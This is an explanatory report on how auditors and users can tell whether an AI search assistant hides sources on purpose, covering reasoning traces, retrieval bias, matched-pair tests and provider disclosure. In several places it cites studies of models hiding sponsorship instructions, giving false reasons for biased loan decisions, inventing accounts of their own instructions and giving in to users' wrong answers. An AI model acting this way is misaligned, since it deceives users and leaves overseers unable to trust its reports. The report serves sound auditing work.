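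Comparing the reasoning with the answer won't reveal a filter that removes documents before the reasoning begins, because the two will then match. Something similar may have happened with R1. About a quarter of the prompts on historical subjects led to a refusal or an off-topic answer, yet the answers R1 did give on those subjects were close to the ones V3 wrote from R1's reasoning. Qiu and colleagues suggest that R1's reasoning may have gone off topic too.

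### Rules that sound harmless

*Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (Shi, Tifft and Xing, 2026) found that models disclosed harmful directives in their reasoning more often than harmless ones. Similarly, Young found that models acknowledged the stolen answer key more than twice as often as the choice they had supposedly made earlier.

A harmless-sounding source rule such as "Prefer journals with a strong reputation" could exclude the three migraine studies as effectively as "hide evidence of harm", and a model may see no reason to comment on it. *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models with a system prompt suggesting that they favor flights from sponsoring airlines. When a user asked to book with a different airline and the model brought up a sponsored flight, the answer did not disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. For Claude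 4.5 Opus the figure was 98%. Models concealed the price much less often, in 21% of cases. A mild commercial instruction can thus easily go unmentioned in answers, though the study did not measure the models' reasoning, which may have been more open.

A model may also give a reason other than the one that drove its decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 judge pairs of loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. In one pair, it treated the same level of debt as a decisive problem in one application and as acceptable in the other. When its decision changed within a pair, only 12.4% of its responses cited religion. Similarly, a model that follows a rule against a journal might dismiss the journal's three studies as too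 small instead of citing the rule.

Paired tests can expose this. A reviewer who can edit the documents could move the same study to another journal and see whether the model still calls it too small. A reviewer who can edit the system prompt could ask 200 health questions with and without the suspected instruction. If 30 answers become more reassuring with it and six become less so, McNemar's test, which Arcuschin and colleagues use for such pairs, compares the two numbers:

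(30 − 6)² / (30 + 6) = 16

Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 10,000 tests. The reviewer can then count how many of the 36 changed answers had reasoning that mentioned the instruction.

### What to record from a reasoning trace

A reasoning trace is still worth reading, and a reviewer should record:

- any mention of an instruction or of a restricted or preferred source, in the model's exact words
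- each document that the model discusses in its reasoning but leaves out of its answer
- the reason it gives for setting a document aside
- any count of the evidence, such as "seven studies", to compare with the reference set
- any sign of a gap, such as a search for a named study that found nothing
- whether the text is the full reasoning or a summary, and how many runs the reviewer read

A mention of a rule is a strong lead, but the reviewer should check it against the system prompt, because a model can be wrong about its own instructions.

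A clean trace is much weaker evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking three explanations are equally likely: there is no rule, the model reads an instruction, or a filter acts before the model reads anything. Suppose also that the model would mention an instruction 70% of the time, about the average in Young's hint tests. One clean trace then lowers the probability of an instruction from 33% to 13% and raises the other two to about 43% each, because both would leave the trace clean. The probability that some rule is at work falls only from 67% to 57%, and it will never fall below 50%, however many clean traces the reviewer reads.

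## Telling deliberate suppression from ordinary retrieval bias

In early 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, put news questions to four AI tools. IPPR's *Revealed* reports that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini never used the BBC, Britain's most popular and trusted news outlet, while ChatGPT used the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the Telegraph in 4%. The BBC had chosen to keep its journalism out of ChatGPT, and in City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* an OpenAI spokesperson says the company respects such choices. Without that information, a reader could take the figures as a sign of a rule against the BBC.

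The gap between the Guardian and the Telegraph is harder to explain. It might come from the Guardian's licensing deals with AI companies, the questions IPPR asked or the way search models rank pages. Even a known block doesn't reliably predict whether an assistant will cite a publisher. Tobitt reported in *AI answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026) that Perplexity cited the BBC widely although the BBC blocks its crawlers.

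### What each explanation predicts

Before looking at any results, an auditor should write down what each ordinary explanation would predict.

| Explanation for a missing page | What the auditor should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| Poor match to the query | The page appears when the query uses the page's own wording |
| Crawler block | The whole site is missing, whatever its pages conclude, and its robots.txt file usually shows the block |
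| Age | Other pages from the same period are missing too |
| Length or layout | A shorter page with the same content appears |
| Habits of the search model | Keyword search finds the page, and similar pages go missing on unrelated topics |
| The model's preference for certain outlets | The page is in the context but not in the answer, and the same text does better under another outlet's name |
| A rule against the source or its views | The page stays missing when none of the above applies |

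The last row works by elimination, so an explanation that the auditor hasn't thought of can pass for a rule.

Crawler blocks can skew the evidence an assistant retrieves, even though each publisher decides only for itself. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) checked the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites. Of the reputable sites with such a file, 60.0% barred at least one AI crawler completely, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share among reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. Many of these crawlers collect training data, and a site that bars them may still admit a search crawler, so the skew in search results is probably smaller. Still, if an assistant cites few reputable newspapers on a topic, the reason may simply be that those newspapers block crawlers.

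### What search models favor

*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested dense retrievers, which are search models that compare embeddings, on pairs of documents that contained the same answer but differed in one other respect. Across 250 queries, the retrievers gave higher scores to documents that were shorter, put the answer first, repeated the name used in the query, or spelled that name as the query did.

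The researchers then tested these features together against the presence of an answer. One document repeated the name but didn't answer the question, while the other had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. Each of the eight retrievers picked the document with the answer in at most 8% of cases. The test was deliberately unfair, and most search engines don't rely on a dense retriever alone. *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In-or Learned from Data?* (2026) cites evidence that keyword search and slower rankers are much less sensitive to where the answer appears. Its own experiments with eight models trace the direction of the position bias to the training data.

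Assistants usually rewrite a question before they search, which helps somewhat. *Masking or Mitigating?* (Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested six retrievers for four of these biases. With the original questions, 21 of the 24 combinations of retriever and bias showed a significant bias, and after a language model rewrote the questions, 13 did. The average bias score fell by 54%, but that score divides the average preference by its uncertainty. Goyal and colleagues attribute the fall to more variable scores, so the preferences themselves may have shrunk much less. The preference for short documents remained the strongest.

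A retriever can also favor text containing the answer its underlying language model predicts. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (Avigad, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2026) tested eight retrievers on pairs of sentences that differed only in the answer. The more strongly the underlying model predicted one answer, the more the retriever tended to favor the sentence containing it, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.52. The effect was weaker but still present when the predicted answer appeared in a sentence about something else. The test sentences were short and artificial, so the effect on full web pages may differ. But this bias could look very much like suppression. If a retriever had learned from older articles that the additive is safe, it might rank new reports of harm lower, and only studies reporting harm would go missing from the results.

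Dates also affect ranking. In an experiment reported in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), researchers added made-up publication dates to passages and had seven language models rank them. All seven moved passages with newer dates up, which made the top half of the list four to 15 months newer on average. Retrievers can also rank AI-written text above similar human writing. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) and *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (2026) both trace this tendency to training.

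All of this could favor the additive's manufacturer. Its web page might be short, recent and written with AI, and might name the additive in every paragraph. A study that reports harm might use the chemical name and give its result on page nine. A search model could select the manufacturer's page every time, regardless of what the page concludes.

### Which outlets the models prefer

Once the pages are in the context, the model may still use some outlets more than others. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models with pairs of news stories that had the same meaning but were attributed to different outlets, and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. The larger models, such as GPT-4.1-Mini, had strong preferences and mostly agreed with one another.

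For each of 3,855 news events, Khan and colleagues then used three real articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Most of the models chose right-leaning outlets least often. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the choices shifted with the names, so the models chose a right-leaning article more often when it carried a left-leaning or centrist outlet's name. Telling the models not to favor any outlet made little difference, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist articles.

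These models had to choose a single article, whereas an assistant can cite several. Some of the preferences were also reasonable. Papers attributed to the *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of comparisons when they were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models given contradictory claims tended to favor those from governments over those from newspapers, and those from newspapers over those from individuals and social media. On the migraine question, that would rank a food agency above a patient's forum post, as most doctors would.

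An auditor can't discover a model's preferences among outlets just by asking the model. Khan and colleagues found that the outlets a model said it preferred often differed from the ones it chose.

Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, extended this work to full searches, in which 12 models wrote their own queries and chose products, hotels or research papers from the results. The researchers compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. For the 12 most common websites, models showed a significant preference for or against the site in 110 of 144 model-website pairs. Models typically selected items from a favored website 15 percentage points more often than items from an average one, and items from a disfavored website 18 points less often.

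In some pairs of items, one item met one fewer requirement than the other, and the model selected only one of them. It selected the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a preferred website and the better item came from a dispreferred one. With the websites reversed, it selected the worse item 2% of the time. Some of that gap may reflect real advantages that the list of requirements missed. To isolate the effect of the name, Song and colleagues swapped the websites' names and kept the items' text fixed. The preferred name raised an item's chance of selection by 2.5 to 65 percentage points, depending on the model and the kind of item.

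When a page gave no price, models often justified their choice by assuming that a familiar shop would be cheap. Adding the same suitable price to both products reduced the preference for the familiar shop in all five models tested, by 3 to 28 points. Telling the models that the web address had nothing to do with the price had almost no effect. Telling them that the *other* shop was usually cheap worked better, lowering the preference by 7 to 23 points, but this replaces one assumption with another and would itself be a source rule.

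Retraining was the most thorough remedy. Before retraining, three small models chose Amazon over three rivals 54% to 63% of the time when the products were equally good. After 5,000 training examples in which Amazon had the better product half the time, they chose it about 50% of the time. The same method can also create a preference. Song and colleagues invented shop names and trained models on examples in which one shop had the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that shop for 70% to 75% of equally good pairs. A developer could create such a preference by accident or on purpose, and an auditor would not find a block list or an instruction in either case.

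### A test with matched pairs

To tell a rule against harm reports from these ordinary biases, an auditor can compare pages that differ only in the suspected feature. For the additive, each pair would have one page that reports harm (the suspect page) and one that reports none (the control page). The two should be alike in topic, match to the query, age, length, kind of publisher and openness to crawlers. Someone who hasn't seen the search results should choose the pages.

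Search results vary from run to run, so the auditor should also decide in advance when a page counts as retrieved, for example when it appears in at least half of ten runs. The ten runs together still provide only one data point for each page.

Suppose there are 40 pairs, each with a suspect page and a control page. The assistant retrieves both pages in ten pairs, neither in eight, only the control page in 18, and only the suspect page in four. It therefore retrieves 70% of the control pages and 35% of the suspect pages.

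The 18 pairs in which both pages had the same outcome say nothing about a difference. If reporting harm made no difference, each of the other 22 pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The exact version of McNemar's test, which suits small numbers, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

p = 2 × [C(22,0) + C(22,1) + C(22,2) + C(22,3) + C(22,4)] / 2²²

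= 2 × (1 + 22 + 231 + 1,540 + 7,315) / 4,194,304 ≈ 0.004

Chance alone would produce such a result about four times in 1,000, so something that distinguishes the two groups probably affects retrieval. This does not mean that suppression is 99.6% likely. The cause could be the pages' conclusion or something that goes with it, such as the number of other sites that link to them. Suppose control pages have more links, and that this alone gives them a two-in-three chance of being the retrieved page whenever only one of the pair appears. Control pages would then be the ones retrieved in at least 18 of 22 such pairs about 10% of the time. A fairly modest difference that the auditor failed to match could therefore explain the result.

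An auditor who controls the search tool can avoid most of this problem by changing only the publisher's name or only the study's conclusion, as Khan and Song and their colleagues did.

A single pair of queries proves very little. Lubin, in *Google AI Overview appears to block results on searches*, reported for the Independent that Google gave no AI summary for "is trump in cognitive decline" but gave one for the same question about Joe Biden. Google replied that its systems decide automatically where a summary is useful, are "not always 100 percent consistent" and may show only links for current events. Trump was the sitting president and Biden was not, so other serving leaders would have made a better comparison. Bringing p below 0.05 takes at least six pairs, all differing in the same direction.

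### Narrowing down the cause

A comparison topic can show whether the bias appears only where the operator has a motive. The auditor could repeat the test with another company's additive, in which the operator has no interest. If harm reports lose by 18 to 4 there too, the search system probably disfavors such pages in general. If the split is 11 to 11, the suspicion grows, but only modestly. A significant result on one topic and an insignificant result on the other do not prove that the two differ, though they are often treated as proof. Fisher's exact test, which compares proportions in small samples, gives p ≈ 0.055 for the difference between 18–4 and 11–11. With twice as many pairs and the same proportions, p would be well below 0.01.

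Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) shows how to test an innocent explanation. The University of Toronto research group looked for well-known people whose names Microsoft's Bing never suggested as users typed, although people often searched for them. In Bing's version for English speakers in the United States, the group found 32 such names in Chinese characters. Thirty belonged to party leaders, dissidents or others who are politically sensitive in China. The same was true of 11 of 120 randomly chosen names that Bing did suggest, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

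For names in the Latin alphabet, the evidence was much weaker. Politically sensitive Chinese names made up 11 of the 641 missing names and one of the 120 in the comparison group, which Citizen Lab reported as inconclusive (p = 0.41). To test whether Bing was simply bad at suggesting Chinese names in Latin letters, Citizen Lab also compared eight missing names of that kind with 120 that Bing did suggest. All eight were politically sensitive, compared with 18 of the 120. If Bing had dropped such names at random, the chance of that result would have been about one in a million.

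Of the names in Chinese characters that Bing censored, 93.8% were politically sensitive. The news site VICE misreported this as Bing censoring 93.8% of politically sensitive names, when Bing still suggested many others. An auditor should make clear which percentage a report gives, because the two can be very different.

Another check is to try the same index under a different operator. Citizen Lab found the same kind of gap in DuckDuckGo, which takes its suggestions from Bing. DuckDuckGo told VICE that it doesn't actively censor anything unless the law requires it, and a gap inherited from Bing is consistent with that statement. When two operators' assistants share an index, a gap in both suggests that the cause is the index or its supplier, while a gap in only one suggests that the cause is that operator's rules, ranker or model.

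The timing of a change can also help distinguish suppression from bias. IPPR (2026) warns that the sources behind AI answers can change overnight. Suppose the assistant retrieves half of the harm reports on Monday and a tenth of them from Tuesday on, but still retrieves half of the control pages. A general fault in the index would probably have affected both groups. The auditor should then check whether the publishers changed their robots.txt files that week. The Internet Archive often has old copies of these files, which Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used to track blocking over 20 months. A new model with different preferences could also produce a sudden change, so the date narrows the possible causes but doesn't identify the right one.

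### Testing many topics

If no suppression rule exists and an auditor tests 20 independent topics at a significance threshold of 0.05, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 20 topics it becomes 0.05/20 = 0.0025, so the migraine result of 0.0043 no longer passes. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it misses many real effects.

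The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which Song and colleagues used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the results that pass. The auditor sorts the m results from the smallest p to the largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ 0.05 × k/m

where k is its place in the order. That result passes, along with every smaller one. Suppose the four smallest of 20 results are 0.0004, 0.0043, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The limits for the first four places are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so three topics pass, including migraine. Bonferroni would have passed only one.

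Benjamini–Hochberg suits a broad search for topics that deserve a closer look, and Bonferroni is better for a public accusation. Neither can correct for topics that the auditor tried and didn't report. If the auditor chose migraine because its results already looked odd, the auditor needs new pairs to test it.

### Recording what remains unresolved

An audit will usually lack some of the evidence it needs. For example, the operator may refuse to show its domain list, or the provider may not log the pages that a filter removed. Recording only "no rule found" in such cases can mislead readers into thinking that there is no rule.

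*Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter way to keep records. It addresses a different kind of omission, such as an answer that recommends a product based on a review without mentioning that the seller paid the reviewer. The auditor decides whether the source has a relevant relationship, whether the answer adopts the source's claim, whether the relationship matters to that claim and whether the answer discloses the relationship. Each judgment can be yes, no or unresolved, and if any is unresolved, so is the overall finding.

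Four judgments with three possible values each give 3⁴ = 81 combinations. One of these is an omission, 15 are not, and 65 are unresolved. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. If a single decisive "no" were enough to clear an answer, 66 combinations would have a definite result instead of 16. They have tested their software only on synthetic records, which shows that it applies the rules consistently, but not that people will make the judgments correctly.

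The same approach can work for missing sources, with a separate entry for each claim:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A relevant page is missing | A reference set and repeated runs |
| Pages with a certain feature go missing more often | Matched pairs, or the same page with only that feature changed |
| A rule causes this | The text of the rule, or a test with the rule switched on and off |
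| Someone intended the effect | A document or an admission that gives the reason |

It seems sensible to require less evidence to rule out suppression than to find it. If the supposedly missing page appears in the answer, nobody needs to see the domain list. A finding of suppression should still require every claim in the first three rows to hold. In the migraine audit, if the operator won't share its settings, the first two entries are "yes" and the last two are "unresolved". The auditor can publish that the assistant retrieves harm reports less often, but should add that the cause is unknown.

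### From a pattern to a purpose

The last row of the table is the hardest to establish. Search results can show that harm reports are missing, and switching a rule off can show that the rule is responsible, but neither can show why somebody wrote the rule. For the 100-patient minimum, an email asking for a threshold high enough to exclude the three migraine studies would prove that the exclusion was deliberate.

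Microsoft admitted an error in response to the Bing study but left much unexplained. The company told VICE that it had fixed a "technical error", a misconfiguration that had kept some valid suggestions from appearing for a small number of users, but that it couldn't reproduce other examples. Jeffrey Knockel of Citizen Lab replied that the censorship fluctuates over time and sometimes increases.

Microsoft's account fits the statistics and could be true. Bing censors political names in China to comply with the law there, and someone may have applied the same list to Americans by mistake. If so, the names were suppressed, because a list that targeted them caused the gap, but nobody was trying to steer American users. Citizen Lab concluded only that some process disproportionately targeted politically sensitive names, which the data support, without making a claim about intent.

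Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump is a stronger case, because xAI confirmed that it existed. But the only public evidence of its purpose is the account of an xAI co-founder, who had an obvious interest in presenting it as an honest mistake. An admission is most convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests or when documents from the time support it.

How much proof an auditor needs depends on how the finding will be used. A well-tested pattern is enough to warn users or ask the operator for its rules, and the operator can restore missing studies without proof of motive. To accuse a named person of manipulating the answers, the auditor needs evidence of what that person knew and wanted.

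## What a user can check without special access

Most people who doubt an answer want to settle only one question, and they have no search log, reference set or copy of the system prompt. They can still learn a lot about whether the answer is incomplete, but much less about why.

| Step | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Open the cited pages | Unsupported claims, or a publisher with a stake in the answer | Relevant pages that the answer doesn't cite | Accurate citations can make a selective answer look complete |
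| 2. Ask for the strongest opposing evidence | Evidence that the assistant can reach but left out | Evidence that a filter blocks | A thin case can pass for the whole opposing case |
| 3. Name a missing source and ask about it | Whether the assistant can find it | The real reason for its absence | The model may invent a reason |
| 4. Paste the source in and ask again | Whether it changes the conclusion | Why it was missing | Two answers can differ by chance |
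| 5. Ask a second assistant | New sources to ask the first one about | Gaps that both assistants share | Agreement can look like independent confirmation |
| 6. Run an ordinary search | Pages that neither assistant mentioned | Pages that the search engine lacks | It is easy to land on the assistant's own sources again |

Someone who can't think of a missing source should run the ordinary search first and then return to steps 3 and 4.

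Huo reports that less than two weeks before the 2026 US midterm elections, NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann at the top, said he had the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a website, the Kalamazoo Beacon. A voter who got this answer might reasonably wonder what it had left out.

### Opening the cited pages

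The Beacon looks like a local newspaper, but all 16 of its stories are about McCann. A voter who browsed the site would have good reason to distrust the citation. The voter couldn't learn from the site who runs it, and NPR couldn't find out either.

Fact-checkers recommend *lateral reading*, which *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes as leaving a page to look for independent evidence. This can work when a publisher's name reveals nothing. Novaknown cites two sites that covered Alaska's Senate race, The Alaska Independent and The Alaska Navigator. A local newspaper traced the first to a group called American Independent Media and the second to the Republican-aligned One Nation.

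Citations can make people trust an answer more even if they never open the links. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when they were random. People who checked the citations reported less trust, though that may be partly because skeptical people are more likely to check.

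A cited page may also mention a source that the answer lacks, which the user can then ask about.

### Asking for the other side

Before blaming the assistant, users can check how they worded the question. In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked people to pick a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure of and write a search query about it. The queries tended to lean toward what people already believed, although only 8% said they meant to confirm their beliefs.

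A slanted question can also push the evidence against it down the search results. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) reports a test in which a standard ranker placed a passage correcting the user's mistake in the top five results for 66.8% of slanted questions, while a ranker designed for such questions did so for 77.8%. The voter can therefore open a new chat and ask what each candidate has proposed on the cost of living, then ask for the strongest evidence against the ranking, with links.

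An answer that mentions the opposing view can still be slanted enough to affect what readers believe. Leung and Urminsky gave people ChatGPT's replies to slanted queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". The replies mentioned the opposing view, but the beliefs of people who read different versions still differed by about half a standard deviation on nuclear energy, gas prices and crime. Prompting people to correct for their narrow searches had little effect. They updated their beliefs more when the researchers changed the search engine or chatbot to return broader results. A user can probably come closest to that change by asking for opposing evidence, although these experiments didn't test whether such a request uncovers sources that a rule has removed.

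The reply needs checking too. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested AI conversations that argued against people's conspiracy beliefs. Of those who started above the midpoint of the belief scale, 23% ended below it. That is a good result when the AI's facts are right, but it also means a reply full of specific facts can change people's beliefs substantially.

An assistant can also argue one side regardless of the overall balance of evidence. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assigned models a position, told them not to concede and had them choose evidence from a supplied set of sources. A case built this way can't include a source the model never received. In the migraine example, the assistant would present the three harm reports that got past the filter, and the user might think there were no others.

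### Naming a source and pasting it in

Suppose a voter asks ChatGPT about the candidates' proposals on living costs, and it never mentions a local newspaper article that covers all of them. The voter could then ask what that newspaper has reported about the race. If ChatGPT finds the article, the article isn't completely blocked. If not, the voter can add "/robots.txt" to the newspaper's web address to see whether the site disallows OpenAI's crawler.

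The assistant's explanation for the omission deserves little weight. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked models to predict their own behavior in nine kinds of test. The models' predictions were no better than their answers to the same questions about "capable AI agents in general", and they understated their own harmful behavior. Questions about instructions are somewhat different because a model can read its system prompt, but it can also make up the contents.

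In May 2025, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci text that it said was a change to its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned readers not to trust it, because chatbots invent things. When X later suspended Grok's account, Grok gave a political explanation, and Elon Musk replied that it "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", according to Vice's *Elon Musk’s Grok Got Suspended on Twitter*. Musk isn't neutral, but a model usually has no access to that kind of information. xAI's confirmation established that Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore certain sources was real.

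Arguing with the assistant can make its answers worse. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open-weight models passages that contained the right answer to a question. When a user insisted on a wrong answer, the accuracy of Nemotron, a small Nvidia model, fell from 73% to 40%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell from 95% to 82%, and it declined to answer more often than it accepted the wrong answer. The other two models lost less than four percentage points. Nemotron's accuracy also fell 16 points when its own earlier wrong answer was still in the conversation, so it's a good idea to use a new chat for each test.

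Pasting a page's text into the chat works better than relying on the assistant to open the page. When Pagadala and colleagues put a page with the answer at the top of the search results, two models opened a decisive source in only 36% to 46% of runs. Putting the key passage in the context raised accuracy by a further 35 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 18 for Nemotron. The strongest commercial assistants may well be better at opening the right page.

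The voter can ask the original question in several new chats, half of them with the article pasted in. This is an informal add-back test, and the chats without the article show how much the answer varies from chat to chat. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) made a similar comparison on 1,248 wrong answers for which the model had lacked relevant paragraphs. Supplying those paragraphs corrected 26.8% of the answers, while asking again with the same evidence corrected 1.4%.

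Three chats of each kind will reveal only a large effect. The assistant may also rely heavily on the article just because the user supplied it. It helps to also paste in an equally good article that favors the other conclusion.

### Asking elsewhere

A second assistant is most useful for finding leads. Huo found that Google's products avoided promoting the imitation news sites, so a voter who tried one of those products would probably have seen different sources and might have looked more closely at the Beacon. But assistants often cite different pages for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

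Agreement between assistants is also weak evidence, because they may use the same index or share a slant. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) describes a test of four chatbots on more than 3,100 news questions. When their answers were biased, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left and Grok mostly leaned right, so a user who compared only the first three would have found much the same slant in each. Paying for a premium version may not help either. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* reports that premium chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones in the Tow Center's 2025 test.

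An ordinary search usually offers more variety than an AI search. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) analyzed 2.8 million search results from 2024 and 2025 and found that AI results varied less than traditional ones in every category of information. It is better to scroll past any AI summary at the top of the page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that these summaries rejected foreign governments' false claims less reliably than chatbots did, though they still rejected most.

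Checking an answer against sources the assistant didn't use also takes some effort. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and found that they often checked its answers against the sources it had used. A second search engine or a specialist database, such as PubMed for the migraine question, is a better check.

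### Warnings, stance labels and source ratings

Software could do some of this checking for users. The 2017 study of the British election by Epstein and colleagues, which had 3,600 participants, included two kinds of warning. Some participants saw a banner naming the candidate the results favored, and others saw the banner plus a label on each result. About half the people in the slanted groups would have preferred the favored candidate at the start, so the gain in percentage points is about half the VMP.

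| Warning | VMP | Approximate gain in percentage points | People who showed awareness of the slant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 20 | 8.1% |
| Banner | 22.1% | 11 | 21.5% |
| Banner and labels | 13.8% | 7 | 23.4% |

As in the 2015 experiments, noticing the slant without help didn't protect people. Among those who saw no warning, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 68% for people who noticed the slant and 37% for the rest.

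The warnings would be harder to use against a source rule. The experimenters had created the slant, so they could name its direction with certainty. People who saw the labels also spent more time on lower-ranked results, but if a rule removes pages, users can't find them further down the list. A vague warning that something may be missing would probably be much less effective. Epstein and colleagues cite an earlier study of vaccination searches in which generic warnings had little or no effect unless they came with clear facts.

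Stance labels, which mark each result as for, against or neutral, have weaker support. Cau and Tintarev (2024), in *Navigating the Thin Line*, gave 257 people with strong opinions a list of results about atheism, intellectual property or school uniforms. Some lists leaned heavily against the participant's view. People who saw labels clicked on a somewhat wider range of views, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.026, against the study's threshold of 0.006).

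Of the 257 participants, 49 (19%) gave up without clicking on anything. When Cau and Tintarev excluded them, the effect of the labels became significant, but excluding them is risky because the labels could have influenced who gave up. Cau and Tintarev suggest that some of these participants left because the results opposed their views. The evidence for this is thin, since 65% of those who left had seen the heavily slanted lists, compared with about half of all participants. Labels don't seem to be the main cause, because more of the people who left slanted lists had seen them without labels than with them.

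NewsGuard's paid browser extension has shown source ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini since May 2026 (NewsGuard, 2026). The Russian state news agency TASS, for example, gets 15 out of 100. NewsGuard's announcement includes no test of whether the scores improve users' judgment. Labels can also be hard to interpret, and *From Tool to Teacher* (2026) notes that users are rarely told where tags such as "Highly Cited" come from.

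Even perfect ratings would cover only the cited sources. If the seven remaining migraine studies all come from respected journals, the user will see seven good scores. In June, NewsGuard (2026) also launched a chatbot that draws only on 12,000 publishers vetted by its journalists. NewsGuard openly declares this rule, but users will have to look elsewhere to find out what it excludes.

### How suspicious the voter should be

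Suppose the newspaper's article is missing from five fresh answers, an ordinary search finds it, and ChatGPT ranks the candidates differently once the voter pastes it in. The voter can then be confident that the original answer relied on promotional material and left out something important.

A rule against the newspaper is still unlikely. Suppose the voter initially put the chance of a rule at 1% and expected ChatGPT to cite the article in a quarter of its answers if there was no rule. All five answers would then omit it 24% of the time without a rule, and almost always with one, so the five omissions raise the probability of a rule to only about 4%. The ordinary search adds little evidence, because ChatGPT's results often differ from Google's. The voter would have more reason to suspect a rule if ChatGPT regularly cited the newspaper on neighboring races but could not find this article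 even by its headline.

NPR's findings point to someone outside OpenAI. The Beacon is one of ten sites that each promote a single Democrat in a competitive House race, and the security firm VisionHeight linked them to a larger group of 37. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of NPR's test answers, about half, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026). If the unknown operators built the sites to influence chatbots, this was hidden steering by adding pages, and they didn't need to suppress any. The voter has enough evidence to disregard the ranking and report the citation to OpenAI, but not to accuse the company of hiding other candidates' plans.

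### Omissions a user will probably miss

A user is unlikely to find a document that they have never heard of and that no available page mentions. If the three migraine studies are missing from an index that both assistants and the search engine share, the whole routine may fail to find them, and asking for opposing evidence would even make the result look more thorough. A headache specialist who remembers the studies would help more than another prompt.

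Rules that apply only some of the time are also very hard to detect. If a rule lowered an article's chance of being cited from 25% to 10%, a user would need about 100 answers from before the change and 100 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and few people will have saved that many earlier answers.

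## What providers would have to disclose or prove

Providers and operators hold much of the evidence that users and outside auditors lack. An operator can read its own list of blocked domains, and a provider can log each search and the results its filters remove. Each kind of disclosure would reveal only some omissions.

| Disclosure | Omissions it would expose | Omissions it would miss | Closest current practice |
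|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Those caused by an instruction to ignore or distrust a source | Those caused by settings, the index or the ranker | xAI and Anthropic publish theirs in part |
| Domain lists | Blocked sites, and everything a short allowed list shuts out | Single pages removed in other ways | Operators see their own lists, and users normally don't |
| Every page consulted | Pages the model read but left out of its answer | Pages removed before the model could read them | OpenAI gives developers a list it describes as complete |
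| Notice of removed results | Any removal the provider reports | Pages pushed far down the ranking | Google Search, for some legal removals |
| Retrieval logs | Results a filter dropped, if the log starts before the filter | Pages that were never in the index | Providers can keep logs privately |

Suppose an operator's exclusion list removed the three migraine studies. The system prompt and the list of pages consulted would both look normal, because the model never received the studies. Only the exclusion list, a removal notice or a log of the search results before filtering would show that they had been removed.

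Developers get more information than ordinary users do. In September 2025, for example, Perplexity began offering them direct access to its search results, a ranked list that no model has edited. But like the records that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give developers, this list starts with what the search returned, so the three studies would be missing from it too.

### Removal notices and logs

When Google removes a link after a copyright complaint, its notice can point to a copy of the complaint in Lumen, a public archive of takedown requests, where readers can find out who asked for the removal. For searches on people's names in Europe, Google has used a vaguer notice that some results may have been removed. It has shown this notice for most names, because showing it only when results had been removed would draw attention to the person who requested the removal. This protects privacy, but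 readers can't tell from the notice whether any results were removed from their search.

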